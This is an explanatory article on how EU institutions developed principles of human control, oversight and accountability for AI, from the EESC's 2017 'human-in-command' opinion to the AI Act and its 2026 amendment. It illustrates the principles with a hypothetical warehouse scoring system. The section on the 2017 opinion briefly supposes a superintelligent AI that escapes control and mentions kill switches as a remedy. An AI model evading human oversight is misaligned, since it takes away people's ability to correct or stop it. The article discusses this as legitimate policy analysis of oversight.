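# Human control and accountability principles for AI in European policy documents

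## The institutions, their texts and the basic terms

Since 2017 the institutions of the European Union (EU) have held that people must stay in control of artificial intelligence (AI) and answer for what it does. They first set this out in non-binding opinions and ethics guidelines. The AI Act of 2024, an EU law on how companies and public bodies may build and use AI systems, turned part of this principle into legal duties. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes, such as hiring, where a mistake can do serious harm.

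Few people openly oppose the principle of human control over AI, but they disagree about what it requires. For some, it means deciding whether to give a task to a machine at all. Others want supervision that gets stricter as the stakes rise, or rely on making someone explain the decision and accept liability when it goes wrong. Trade unions focus first on workers whose jobs change or disappear. Critics reply that the human in charge is largely symbolic and signs off on decisions the machine has in effect already made. Much of this disagreement depends on whether people who check a machine's output notice its mistakes.

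### Who speaks for Europe

Several institutions shape EU policy on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and publishes policy papers. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the European Union, made up of national ministers, amend the proposals and adopt them together. The European Council, a separate body, is the regular meeting of heads of state or government. It gives direction but passes no laws. In *Artificial intelligence in the European Union*, Ulnicane (2022) traces the Commission's first AI strategy to a Parliament resolution of February 2017 and an invitation from the European Council that October.

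Most of these institutions took part in making the amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in 2025. Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March 2026, reached agreement with the Council, and on 16 June adopted a position that corresponds to the final act (European Parliament, 2026). The act is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. Its preamble also cites an opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee.

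The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which dates from the Rome Treaties of 1957, only advises and cannot amend or block a law. According to the European Commission's *Relations with Consultative Committees*, its 329 members serve renewable five-year terms in three groups, for employers, employees and civil society organisations, and meet in plenary nine times a year. The EESC matters more on this subject than its powers suggest because it took up AI early, calling in a May 2017 opinion for people to stay in command of machines.

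National employers' federations and trade unions help to fill the seats of the EESC, which has an advisory role. Employers and workers are also represented at European level by organisations that the EU calls "social partners", among them BusinessEurope and the European Trade Union Confederation. The EU treaties let the social partners negotiate agreements with each other. Their national members then carry out these agreements, or the Council can turn them into EU law if the social partners jointly request it.

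The Commission also appoints outside experts. In June 2018 it set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment, as Nathalie Smuha explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) after a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The guidelines are the group's work, although people often cite them as the Commission's. The Commission responded separately in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where it supported the group's main requirements and invited companies and public bodies to try them out. Niklas and Dencik's *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which maps the EU bodies active in the field, also lists a second expert group, on liability,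 as well as the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and its data protection supervisor.

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the EU, based in Strasbourg, with 46 member states and its own court, the European Court of Human Rights. Countries outside Europe may join its AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists signatures from Canada and Japan. The EU signed the treaty in September 2024 and, according to the Council of Europe (2026), ratified it on 15 May 2026.

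### What each kind of text can do

*Article 288* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, available on EUR-Lex, sets out the legal force of each type of EU act. A regulation binds in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. A directive binds each member state to a result but leaves the form and methods to the national authorities, so each country must first write it into its own law. A decision binds those it addresses. Recommendations and opinions have no binding force.

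Where employers find their duties under EU law depends on whether the law is a regulation or a directive. Companies in Lisbon and Warsaw look to the same AI Act, because it is a regulation. For their duties under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which concerns people who find work through apps, they have to look to Portuguese and Polish law. A regulation can still leave room for national rules. As amended, Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows the EU and its member states to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and to allow collective agreements that do so. The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the amended version in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

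The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), by which the EU joined the Council of Europe's convention, is one of the few decisions on this subject.

Most of what European bodies have written about human control is soft law, meaning official texts that guide conduct but bind no one. Of these texts, Article 288 lists only recommendations and opinions. EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments* explains that resolutions, communications and white papers grew out of the institutions' practice. Parliament uses a resolution to take a political position, sometimes with a request that the Commission propose a law. The Commission uses a communication to set out its policy, and a white paper to present ideas for legislation before drafting it. Ethics guidelines from an expert group have even less official standing, because the experts hold no office. The European Commission wrote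 that the 2019 guidelines "do not create any new legal obligations".

The EESC writes opinions either on its own initiative or at the request of another institution, and neither kind has legal force. It wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) on its own initiative, as well as a 2018 opinion on jobs with the same main title. *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019) responded to a June 2019 request from the Commission about the Commission's own communication.

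Nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring a soft-law text. Nor can anyone ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul a recommendation or an opinion, though many other acts can be challenged this way, according to EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law*. Soft law has instead helped prepare legislation. Parliament's 2017 resolution helped bring about the Commission's 2018 strategy, which led to the guidelines, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere have mostly stayed with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU opted for binding rules.

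The table is a selection. Niklas and Dencik found more than 240 EU documents from 2018 alone that mention AI.

| Date | Text | Issued by | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | General Data Protection Regulation | Parliament and Council | Binding; applies since May 2018 |
| February 2017 | Resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics | Parliament | None |
| May 2017 | Opinion on artificial intelligence | EESC | None |
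| April 2018 | Communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* | Commission | None |
| September 2018 | Opinion on AI and jobs | EESC | None |
| December 2018 | Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence | Commission | None |
| April 2019 | Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI | High-Level Expert Group on AI | None |
| April 2019 | Communication on building trust in AI | European Commission | None |
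| October 2019 | Opinion on that communication | EESC | None |
| February 2020 | White Paper on Artificial Intelligence | Commission | None |
| June 2020 | Framework Agreement on Digitalisation | Social partners | Commits the signatories' members; not EU law |
| April 2021 | Proposal for the AI Act | Commission | None until adopted |
| June 2024 | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Parliament and Council | Binding; in force since August 2024, applies in stages |
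| September 2024 | Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (opened for signature) | Council of Europe | Treaty; binds those that ratify it, once in force |
| October 2024 | Platform Work Directive | Parliament and Council | Binds member states as to the result |
| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, at the Commission's invitation | Voluntary |
| April 2026 | Decision (EU) 2026/1080 | Council of the European Union | Binding |
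| July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | European Parliament and Council | Binding; in force since July 2026 |

The 2021 proposal and the 2024 Act differ in wording, sometimes on important points, so a quotation from one may not apply to the other.

### A warehouse with 400 workers

A hypothetical case helps clarify the terms. A company buys a system that scores each of the 400 workers in its warehouse every week and uses the scores to propose warnings and dismissals. One manager reviews the proposals.

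That makes about 20,800 scores a year. The number of proposals that reach the manager depends on how low a score must fall before the system makes one, and somebody has to choose that threshold. If one worker in twenty scores below it, the manager gets 20 proposals a week. If one in four does, the manager gets 100, which leaves 24 minutes for each in a 40-hour week with no other work.

Algorithmic management means software that assigns, monitors, evaluates or disciplines workers, or helps managers do so. Not all of it is AI in the legal sense. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online text of the AI Act's definitions, defines AI partly by whether a system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet that only adds up parcels per hour would probably not meet this definition. The warehouse system is assumed here to meet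 it. That system then also falls within a high-risk area, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists tools for managing workers among the high-risk uses.

The AI Act divides duties between two main parties. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In this example, the provider is the software firm that sells the scoring system. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, as the warehouse company does. The manager works for the deployer but is not the deployer. If the company had built the system itself for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer. A worker who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. In its 2019 paper, the Commission called the deployer the "user".

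In a footnote to that paper, the European Commission defined three other terms for people's role in relation to the machine. *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. For example, no warning goes out until the manager has approved it. *Human-on-the-loop* means that a person takes part in the design and monitors the operation but does not handle each decision. Warnings then go out automatically, while the manager watches the weekly totals and steps in if the night shift suddenly gets most of them. *Human-in-command*, the phrase in the EESC's press release on its 2017 opinion, means that people decide whether, when and how an AI system is used, and can override or stop it. The directors could refuse to let the system propose dismissals, or switch it off altogether.

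One workplace can fit several of these descriptions, or fit one only in part. The warehouse has a human in the loop for warnings and dismissals but not for the scores, since nobody checks all 400 each week. A low score that triggers no proposal may still affect how a supervisor treats someone. The manager in the loop may have had no say in whether the company bought the system. *Human oversight*, the AI Act's term, is narrower than human-in-command. It covers people monitoring, interpreting, overriding and stopping a high-risk system while it is in use.

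*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For example, a manager may approve a system's recommendation to warn a worker with a low score because the scores are usually right, even though the worker's scanner was broken all week.

### Before, during and after

People can also exercise control at different times. Before use, the company decides whether to buy the system, what should count towards the score, where to set the threshold and whether dismissal is an option. During use, the manager can reject a proposal or suspend the system. After a decision, a dismissed worker can demand an explanation, a correction or money. *Retrospective accountability* means establishing, after a decision or a harm, who owes these things. The term is descriptive, not legal, and is narrower than "accountability" in the European texts. In 2019, the European Commission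 asked for accountability both before and after a system goes into operation, including audits and impact assessments.

Choices at one stage limit what people can do at the next. If the threshold is set so that the manager receives 100 proposals a week, the manager has little time to look into any of them. If the company keeps no record of what the manager saw, whoever later examines a dismissal has little evidence to work with. The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command" all describe powers of the people who run the system. A worker who loses her job and later wants to know why instead needs a claim that she can bring herself against the company or the software firm.

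## Machines remain machines and people stay in command

In its February 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament was willing to consider that a sufficiently advanced machine might one day be a defendant in a lawsuit. The EESC was unwilling to consider this and wanted a "human-in-command" approach to AI, in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". The EESC's press release attributes these words to Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of its Workers' Group who drafted the opinion as rapporteur.

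The EESC adopted her text on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the opinion's Polish edition, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017). A reader of Robohub's *Committee to take stance in the European debate on artificial intelligence* (2017) that day would have expected more division, especially over legal personality for robots.

### What the EESC asked for in 2017

The EESC named eleven areas in which AI raises concerns for society: ethics, safety, privacy, transparency, work, education and skills, inequality, law, governance and democracy, warfare, and superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. It called for a common code of ethics, standards for verifying AI systems, and a rule that no system goes into use before it meets safety requirements, including for situations its makers did not foresee. It also backed the call by Human Rights Watch and others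 for a ban on autonomous weapons. On superintelligence, it noted that some experts want a kill switch or reset button for a system that escapes control, repeated the human-in-command principle, and complained that this debate was overshadowing the one about AI already in use.

Muller said that people should be able not only to switch AI off but also to decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including whether they want it to do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions. If a hospital gets a diagnostic system as part of a software package, and nobody discusses whether a machine should be making diagnoses there, the doctors have technical control as long as any of them can override it, but on Muller's account the hospital is not in command. In its opinion, the EESC therefore wanted Europe to settle which decisions people may hand to AI, which they may not, and when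 a human should or must step in, though it did not attempt to list these itself.

The opinion is less clear about who the "people" in command are. In much of the text they are governments, employers and unions, who together can shape how AI enters working life. In the passages on work, however, the EESC uses "human-in-command" to mean that an individual worker keeps enough autonomy and control over her job when she works alongside a machine. The two senses can conflict, since a company's directors can be in command of a system that gives their staff no say.

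### What the formula commits people to

The position combines three claims: machines are not persons, people keep control of them at all times, and people choose which tasks to hand over. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. In February 2017 the European Parliament held that humans must have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and in the same resolution it suggested legal status for robots. The two positions are consistent, because people can control a legal person, as they do a company.

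Denying machines legal personhood is the easiest of these principles to follow, because lawmakers only have to refrain from creating a new legal status. Anyone can check whether they have done so by reading the law. It also changes the least in the workplace, since a system without legal personhood can still score 400 workers with no one supervising it.

Control at all times requires a way to stop the system, a person with the authority and training to use it whenever the system runs, and enough information for that person to know when to do so. The European Parliament addressed some of these requirements in 2017. It wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind the robot's decisions, and its model licence for designers asked for "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". An inspector can press the switch, time the shutdown and check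 the duty roster, but it is much harder to establish whether the person on duty will notice that something is wrong. Even many successful tests cannot prove that people have control at all times, though one failure is enough to disprove it.

Before the purchase, somebody has to decide which tasks to hand over and be free to refuse. Minutes and contracts can show that a board discussed the matter, but they are poor evidence of whether it could have said no, for instance if every competitor already used the same software. The decision also has to remain reversible. The EESC warned in 2017 that people who work with AI may lose key skills, and a company whose supervisors have forgotten how to assess people without a score cannot easily take the task back.

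### The dispute over electronic persons

Members of Parliament worried that victims might have nobody to sue. They reasoned that, under the existing rules, a manufacturer, owner or user is liable if a court can trace the harm to that person and the person could have foreseen and avoided it. If a robot learns from its own experience and makes its own decisions, a court may be unable to trace the harm beyond the robot to a person. The members therefore asked the Commission to study a list of possible solutions when it assessed future legislation. Most concerned insurance, compensation funds and a register of robots. The last was to create, "in the long run", a legal status that would make at least the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

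The European Parliament's resolution went less far on electronic persons than many critics thought. Parliament wrote in it that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". Its list of what the requested law should contain included compulsory insurance and a fund, but not electronic persons. Daily Sabah's *Giving robots legal status breaches human rights, experts warn EU* (2018) nonetheless reports that Parliament approved a proposal to give robots legal status.

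The EESC opposed any form of legal personality for robots, mainly because of its effect on incentives. Liability law compensates victims, but it also gives producers a reason to prevent harm, because they will have to pay for it. Making the robot liable instead would remove that reason. Suppose that a €200,000 repair would prevent €1 million worth of injuries. A producer who has to pay for the injuries will make the repair. If the victims can claim only against a robot whose fund holds €100,000, the producer saves money by leaving the defect alone, and the victims are left €900,000 short. The EESC called this an unacceptable moral hazard. It also expected people to abuse the new legal form. A firm might, for example, assign its riskiest machines the smallest funds.

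Companies are a counterexample, since the law already treats them as persons and limits what their owners can lose. The EESC replied that a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company, but that is too strong, because a company can go bankrupt owing damages that no director or shareholder has to pay.

Opponents of electronic personhood sent an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. According to UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the 220 signatories held that a legal person presupposes natural persons who represent and direct it. A company can settle a claim or buy insurance because people act for it. Somebody would have to do the same for a robot, and a court might as well hold that person liable. The signatories, among them experts in robotics, law and medicine, called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Daily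 Sabah reported. The secretariat of COMECE, which represents Catholic bishops' conferences in the EU, also raised concerns about the paragraph on electronic persons.

By October 2020 the European Parliament had moved most of the way towards the EESC's position. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Parliament still thought that some harms might be impossible to trace to a particular human decision, so it proposed holding liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk, much as the law does with car owners. A draft regulation attached to the resolution states that any change in the law should start by clarifying that AI systems "have neither legal personality nor human conscience". The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

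Parliament had found electronic persons unnecessary and the EESC thought them harmful, but some lawyers reject both views. CDSL's *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a blog post on the website of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that legal personality would enhance liability and that Parliament was wrong. This is plausible if the electronic person has its own money and joins the other defendants instead of replacing them. The producer then still has a reason to prevent harm, and a victim who cannot trace the fault has someone to claim from. But the victim gets the same protection, without a new kind of legal person, if a human or corporate operator is liable without fault and must carry insurance. Parliament proposed this for high-risk systems in 2020.

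The EESC's point about incentives also applies to another of Parliament's 2017 options, which would have let manufacturers, owners and users limit their liability if they paid into a compensation fund. Such a limit can weaken their motive to prevent harm whether or not the robot counts as a legal person.

### Muller's two additions and the later texts

A year after the opinion, Muller named two further ideas she wanted in European texts, according to Solal's (2018) report for the news agency Agence Europe, *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. The first was that the level of risk should determine who decides, and if it is high, a human should make the decision, perhaps with a machine's help. The second was that if a machine does decide, a human must be able to explain the reasons for the decision. She also dismissed criminal liability for machines as absurd, because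 "there will always be a natural person to pursue".

The risk test makes the position more workable because it reserves human attention for decisions where mistakes do the most harm. It also means that machines may make the other decisions. The demand for an explanation is harder to meet. The EESC itself noted in 2017 that neural networks are often black boxes whose decisions even their developers can no longer follow. Taken strictly, Muller's condition would stop such systems from making even trivial decisions, although they could still advise a human who makes them.

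The EESC later softened its position on this. In its October 2019 opinion on human-centric AI, it accepted that an explanation may not be possible for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In such cases, the EESC said, users must at least know the system's limits and risks, and people must stay free to decide differently from the system. It added that oversight might not be enough to establish who is responsible, and asked for rules that assign responsibility to "natural persons or legal entities". This wording would allow a company to be held responsible, whereas Muller had promised that it would be a human being. In a supplementary opinion on cars, the EESC's commission on industrial change asked for a standard form of liability for cases in which nobody can trace how a faulty decision was made.

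In a 2018 opinion on jobs, the EESC wanted "a line in the sand" for how workers and intelligent machines interact. In January 2019 it repeated the formula almost word for word in a position paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, together with the objection that legal personality for AI "would hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law". That November, it applied the formula to driverless vehicles at a conference in Helsinki, as European Interest reported. By then the Commission's expert group had defined "human-in-command" differently.

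Muller was again rapporteur for the EESC's opinion on the proposed AI Act, *KI-Verordnung* (2021) in its German edition, which members adopted by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The emphasis had shifted from control over machines to control over decisions. The EESC's web page on the opinion, *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, uses the human-in-command approach to argue that certain decisions should "remain the prerogative of humans". In the EESC's press release, Muller complained that the proposal had no such notion, although in 2018 she had said that the Commission had taken up her suggestions almost completely. She argued that "not all decisions can be reduced to ones and zeros". Many have a moral side or serious legal consequences, and she gave policing, the courts, housing and education as examples.

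A reserved list of this kind is easier to write into law and enforce than a requirement of human control at all times. A court of appeal can find out whether a judge or a program passed a sentence, but it would have more difficulty finding out whether someone was in control of the program every day it ran.

### Systems that act faster than people

Some machines act too quickly for anyone to intervene. At 130 kilometres an hour a car covers 36 metres every second, so a driver who needs three seconds to look up, grasp the situation and brake travels 108 metres in that time. In 2017 the European Parliament called the driver's reaction time in an unplanned takeover vitally important and asked for realistic values. The EESC's own 2017 list of AI applications includes self-driving cars and automated financial transactions. If control at all times means that a human approves each action, it rules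 out both, along with some of the gains in road safety that the EESC hoped for.

Some official wording seems to rule out machines making any decision for people, which, taken literally, would forbid automatic emergency braking. In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the legal affairs committee wanted technologies that serve people and do not "replace or decide for them".

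Defenders of the formula can reply that people stay in control without constantly intervening, because they set the limits within which the machine acts and can take over, stop it or undo what it has done. An early version of the committee's text, which Statewatch published as *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission*, comes close to this reading with its phrase "retrieval of human control at any time". So does the resolution that Parliament adopted that October. According to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), members wanted it to be possible to deactivate an unsafe system temporarily and restore it to safe functioning.

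This is the best reply, but it works only if people can stop the machine before it does serious harm, or can reverse the harm. In its 2017 code for robotics engineers, Parliament called reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability". A bank, for example, can release a payment that its software wrongly blocked. Nobody can reverse a fatal collision, so the control that matters for driverless cars comes earlier, when people decide whether and where to allow them on the road. In its 2019 opinion on cars, the EESC's commission on industrial change suggested allowing them only on motorways at first, where traffic is simpler, and wanted them to be as safe as trains and aircraft.

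Muller's "if, when and how" covers decisions of that kind, so the objection weakens her broad idea of command less than it weakens the slogan. "At all times" includes seconds in which no human can affect what happens next. It would be more accurate to say that people decide in advance and can regain control.

Switching a system off can also make people less safe. The same members welcomed drivers' ability to switch off assistance systems "at any time" and so keep control of the vehicle. But they credited these systems with reducing deaths, and warned that some drivers turn them off because the added features make driving more complicated.

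### What the position demands of the warehouse

In the warehouse with 400 workers, the need for speed doesn't justify skipping human review, because the scores come out weekly and a warning can wait a day for someone to look at it.

Before buying the system, the directors have to decide whether a machine should score people at all and, separately, whether it should propose dismissals. They must be able to answer no to either question. Under Muller's risk test, losing a job is serious enough that a human must make the decision, with the score as one piece of evidence. The system could probably send reminders to charge the scanners without human approval.

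The manager also has to be able to explain a low score to the worker who received it. The EESC's exception for deep learning hardly applies to this kind of system, because the same 2019 opinion required AI that manages or evaluates workers to be explainable, with known parameters. If the software firm will not disclose what counts towards the score, the company should not buy the product. When a dismissed worker complains, one of the two firms has to answer for the dismissal, and neither can say that the system decided.

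Control at all times means that someone on every shift can suspend the scoring, and that supervisors still know how to judge a colleague's work without it. The company must be able to withdraw a warning and correct the score behind it. Dismissals are much harder to undo, which is another reason not to let the system decide them.

A labour inspector could check much of this by reading the board minutes and the contract, then asking for a trial shutdown on a Sunday night. But in 2017 the EESC set no limit on how many proposals one person may review, so a company could satisfy the inspector on all these points and still send its manager 100 proposals a week.

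## Oversight in degrees, from the expert guidelines to the White Paper

In its ethics guidelines of April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI treated human oversight as one safeguard among several and did not ask for human control at all times. It expected organisations to decide how much oversight a system needs based on what the system does and how much harm it could cause. The Commission carried this idea into its White Paper of February 2020. The European Parliament also accepted it but wanted a firmer guarantee that people could stop a system.

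### Human autonomy and the seven requirements

The expert group considers AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. The group based the ethical part on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a result. The first principle means that people who deal with an AI system should be able to make up their own minds, so the system should not deceive, manipulate or herd them, and its designers should leave them a real choice.

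The group then turned these principles into seven requirements, which it considered equally important: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Agency means that the people who use a system know enough about it to decide for themselves. For example, a patient who knows that software suggested her treatment can ask a doctor for a second opinion. Oversight means that someone keeps a check on the system.

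The EESC had made control over machines a principle in its own right. The expert group instead treated oversight as a means of protecting autonomy and preventing harm, and the European Commission gave the same reason for it in its 2019 communication. If oversight is a means, one can reasonably ask whether something else would work better in a given case, which the EESC's formula does not allow.

In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the 52-person group, called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best text in the world on the subject. He thought "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense, because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The objection matters in practice because a company that advertises a trustworthy product may draw attention away from its own conduct. The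 EESC came close to the same view that October, when it recommended relying more on trustworthy companies and professionals than on algorithms.

### Three forms of oversight and a trade-off

The guidelines offer human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to organise oversight. The group said that intervention in every decision is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

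The group did not elaborate, but a spam filter illustrates both halves of the remark. It sorts messages faster than anyone could read them, and if somebody did read them all, its users would lose their privacy. Intervening in every decision can also weaken oversight, because a person who has to approve thousands of harmless decisions has less attention left for the few that matter.

The expert group held that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The European Commission repeated this almost word for word.

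Suppose that software for reading scans wrongly clears 40 out of every 1,000 patients who have cancer. A doctor also checks each scan and catches 30 of these mistakes, leaving 10 patients undiagnosed. If the hospital removes the doctor, the software must miss no more than 10 in 1,000 for patients to be as safe. Proving this lower rate takes more testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the software misses fewer than 40 in 1,000, a tester needs about 75 scans of cancer patients without a single miss. For fewer than 10 in 1,000, the tester needs about 300.

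The same rule implies that a system with more oversight needs less testing, which can be dangerous if the oversight is poor. If the doctor is tired or trusts the software too much and catches only 5 of the 40 mistakes, 35 patients go home undiagnosed. A developer who tested less because a doctor would be checking has then weakened one safeguard by relying on another that barely works. The rule is sound only if somebody measures how many mistakes the overseer catches, and the group did not require this. Riikka Koulu, a Finnish legal scholar, later warned that human oversight as European policy documents present it could become an empty formality.

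### The assessment list and the stop button

The guidelines end with a list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. Several concern oversight:

- What level of human control suits this system and this use?
- Who is the human in control, and when and with what tools can that person intervene?
- How will the organisation detect that something has gone wrong?
- If the system learns by itself or acts autonomously, are there more specific controls?
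- Is there a stop button, or a procedure to abort an operation safely where needed?
- Does stopping end the whole process, end part of it, or hand control to a person?

The question about what happens after a stop is useful because stopping can itself be dangerous. A driverless car that switches off in the fast lane endangers its passengers, so its makers have to decide whether it should pull over by itself or hand control to a person. The list also asks what an organisation has done to prevent overreliance on the system at work, so the group was aware of automation bias.

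According to the European Commission, organisations could try out the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and the group presented a final version in July 2020. The list remained a self-assessment, and no outside body checks the answers. An organisation can truthfully write that it has a stop button even if nobody on duty would dare to press it.

The trial had a larger effect on policy than on the list. More than 350 organisations took part. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports, as a key result of their feedback, that existing law already reflected some of the seven requirements but did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight in many sectors. This gave the Commission a reason to propose binding rules on these points.

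### What became of human-in-command

Catelijne Muller, who had written the EESC's 2017 opinion, was also a member of the expert group. The guidelines included her phrase "human-in-command" with a new definition. As the European Commission reproduced it, the term means the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. This can include deciding not to use the system in a given situation, setting how much discretion staff have while it runs, or making sure that someone can override it.

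The expert guidelines keep much of the EESC's idea. Command still means more than monitoring a system, because it covers effects on society and includes the power to refuse to use the system. The new version is also easier to apply, because a company can write down how much discretion its staff have, and the guidelines omit the words "at all times".

The power to refuse became narrower, however. Muller had wanted people to decide "if, when and how" to use AI. In the guidelines, deciding "if" is an optional part of command and applies to a particular situation. For example, a hospital could decide not to use its diagnostic software on children because the developer tested it only on adults. The EESC had also wanted Europe to settle whether machines should make some decisions at all, which the definition does not address.

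It also does not specify who is in command, whereas the EESC had in places meant the individual worker. Because organisations fill in the assessment list for their own systems, management will usually decide in practice.

The biggest change was that the group made human-in-command, which the EESC had demanded for every use of AI, one of three options. It wrote that organisations may achieve oversight through a human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop "or" human-in-command approach. An organisation could therefore meet the requirement by assigning someone to monitor a system, even if no one had asked whether to use the system at all.

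### The Commission's communication and the EESC's reply

In a communication published on 8 April 2019, the same day as the guidelines, the European Commission said organisations should apply the seven requirements in proportion to the possible impact. It gave the example that an application that suggests an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than one that misdiagnoses cancer, and could therefore be supervised less strictly.

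Hardly anyone would disagree about those two examples. Software that ranks job applicants is harder to place, because a mistake injures nobody but may keep a person out of work for months. The communication contains no scale for such cases.

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI also include controls from outside the organisation. Public authorities must be able to use their own oversight powers, and external auditors should be able to examine applications that affect fundamental rights. An auditor can check the records against what the overseer was supposed to do, which a self-assessment cannot do reliably.

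The EESC adopted its reply on 30 October 2019 by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. It supported the Commission's approach to oversight as something it had called for in earlier opinions, and did not object to the new meaning of human-in-command. It complained that the Commission had proposed no specific measures on consumer rights, the security of systems or liability. It wanted the EU to work out which problems it could leave to codes of ethics and which needed laws with penalties.

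The EESC also asked that workers learn how to stop the machines they work with in an emergency, which it called the "emergency brake principle". The guidelines require a stop button where needed but leave open who may press it. Under the EESC's principle, the worker next to the robot may press it, since that person is often the first to see that something is wrong and the most likely to get hurt. This restores a little of the individual control that the new definition of human-in-command left out.

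### The White Paper's four forms

In the White Paper of 19 February 2020, the Commission began to turn the expert group's requirements into possible law. The expert group had meant them for all AI systems, but the Commission proposed compulsory rules only for high-risk applications. To count as high-risk, an application had to be in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use had to be risky as well. A hospital's appointment system would not normally qualify, even though healthcare is a risky sector.

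The European Commission named some uses of AI that would count as high-risk in any sector: recruitment, situations that affect workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It included recruitment because work is important to individuals and EU law already addresses equality in employment.

Developers and users of high-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The type and degree of oversight would depend on an application's intended use and its effects on people and companies. The Commission gave four examples of oversight and said there could be others.

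| What people do | The Commission's example |
|---|---|
| Review and approve each output before it takes effect | Only a human may reject an application for social security benefits |
| Review afterwards an output that has already taken effect | An AI system may reject a credit card application, but a human must be able to review the rejection |
| Monitor the system while it runs, and intervene or switch it off | A driverless car has a stop button or procedure for when a human judges that it is unsafe |
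| Set limits on the system when designing it | A driverless car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable |

In the White Paper, the Commission dropped the guidelines' labels and sorted forms of oversight by when people act, which is clearer. Approval in advance is human-in-the-loop, and live monitoring belongs to human-on-the-loop, but review afterwards fits neither label well, because the decision has already taken effect. If a bank reviews only the refusals that customers complain about, customers who do not know they can complain get no human review.

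Calling limits set at the design stage "oversight" stretches the word, since nobody has to be watching when the car stops in fog. But unlike a stop button, a limit that keeps the car at a distance from the vehicle ahead does not depend on how quickly a passenger reacts.

The benefits and credit card examples suggest that the Commission wanted human approval in advance when more is at stake. A family refused social security may be unable to pay its rent, while most people can live for a few weeks without a credit card. But the Commission did not make this a rule, so two companies with equally risky systems could have chosen different forms of oversight and both claimed to follow the White Paper.

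Human-in-command was a general demand in 2017 and one option among several in 2019. The four forms of oversight that the Commission gave as examples in 2020 leave out one part of it, the decision not to use AI.

The scheme also depends heavily on which uses lawmakers classify as high-risk. For other uses, the Commission proposed no new duty of oversight, only existing law and a voluntary quality label. The AI Act later kept this basic division, and its Article 14 made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

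### Parliament's stronger demands

The European Parliament adopted its resolution on an ethical framework for AI on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to its summary. Members agreed with the Commission that the strictest rules should apply to high-risk technologies. But they asked for a law based on "human-controlled" AI, with a public body in each member state to monitor compliance and certify systems.

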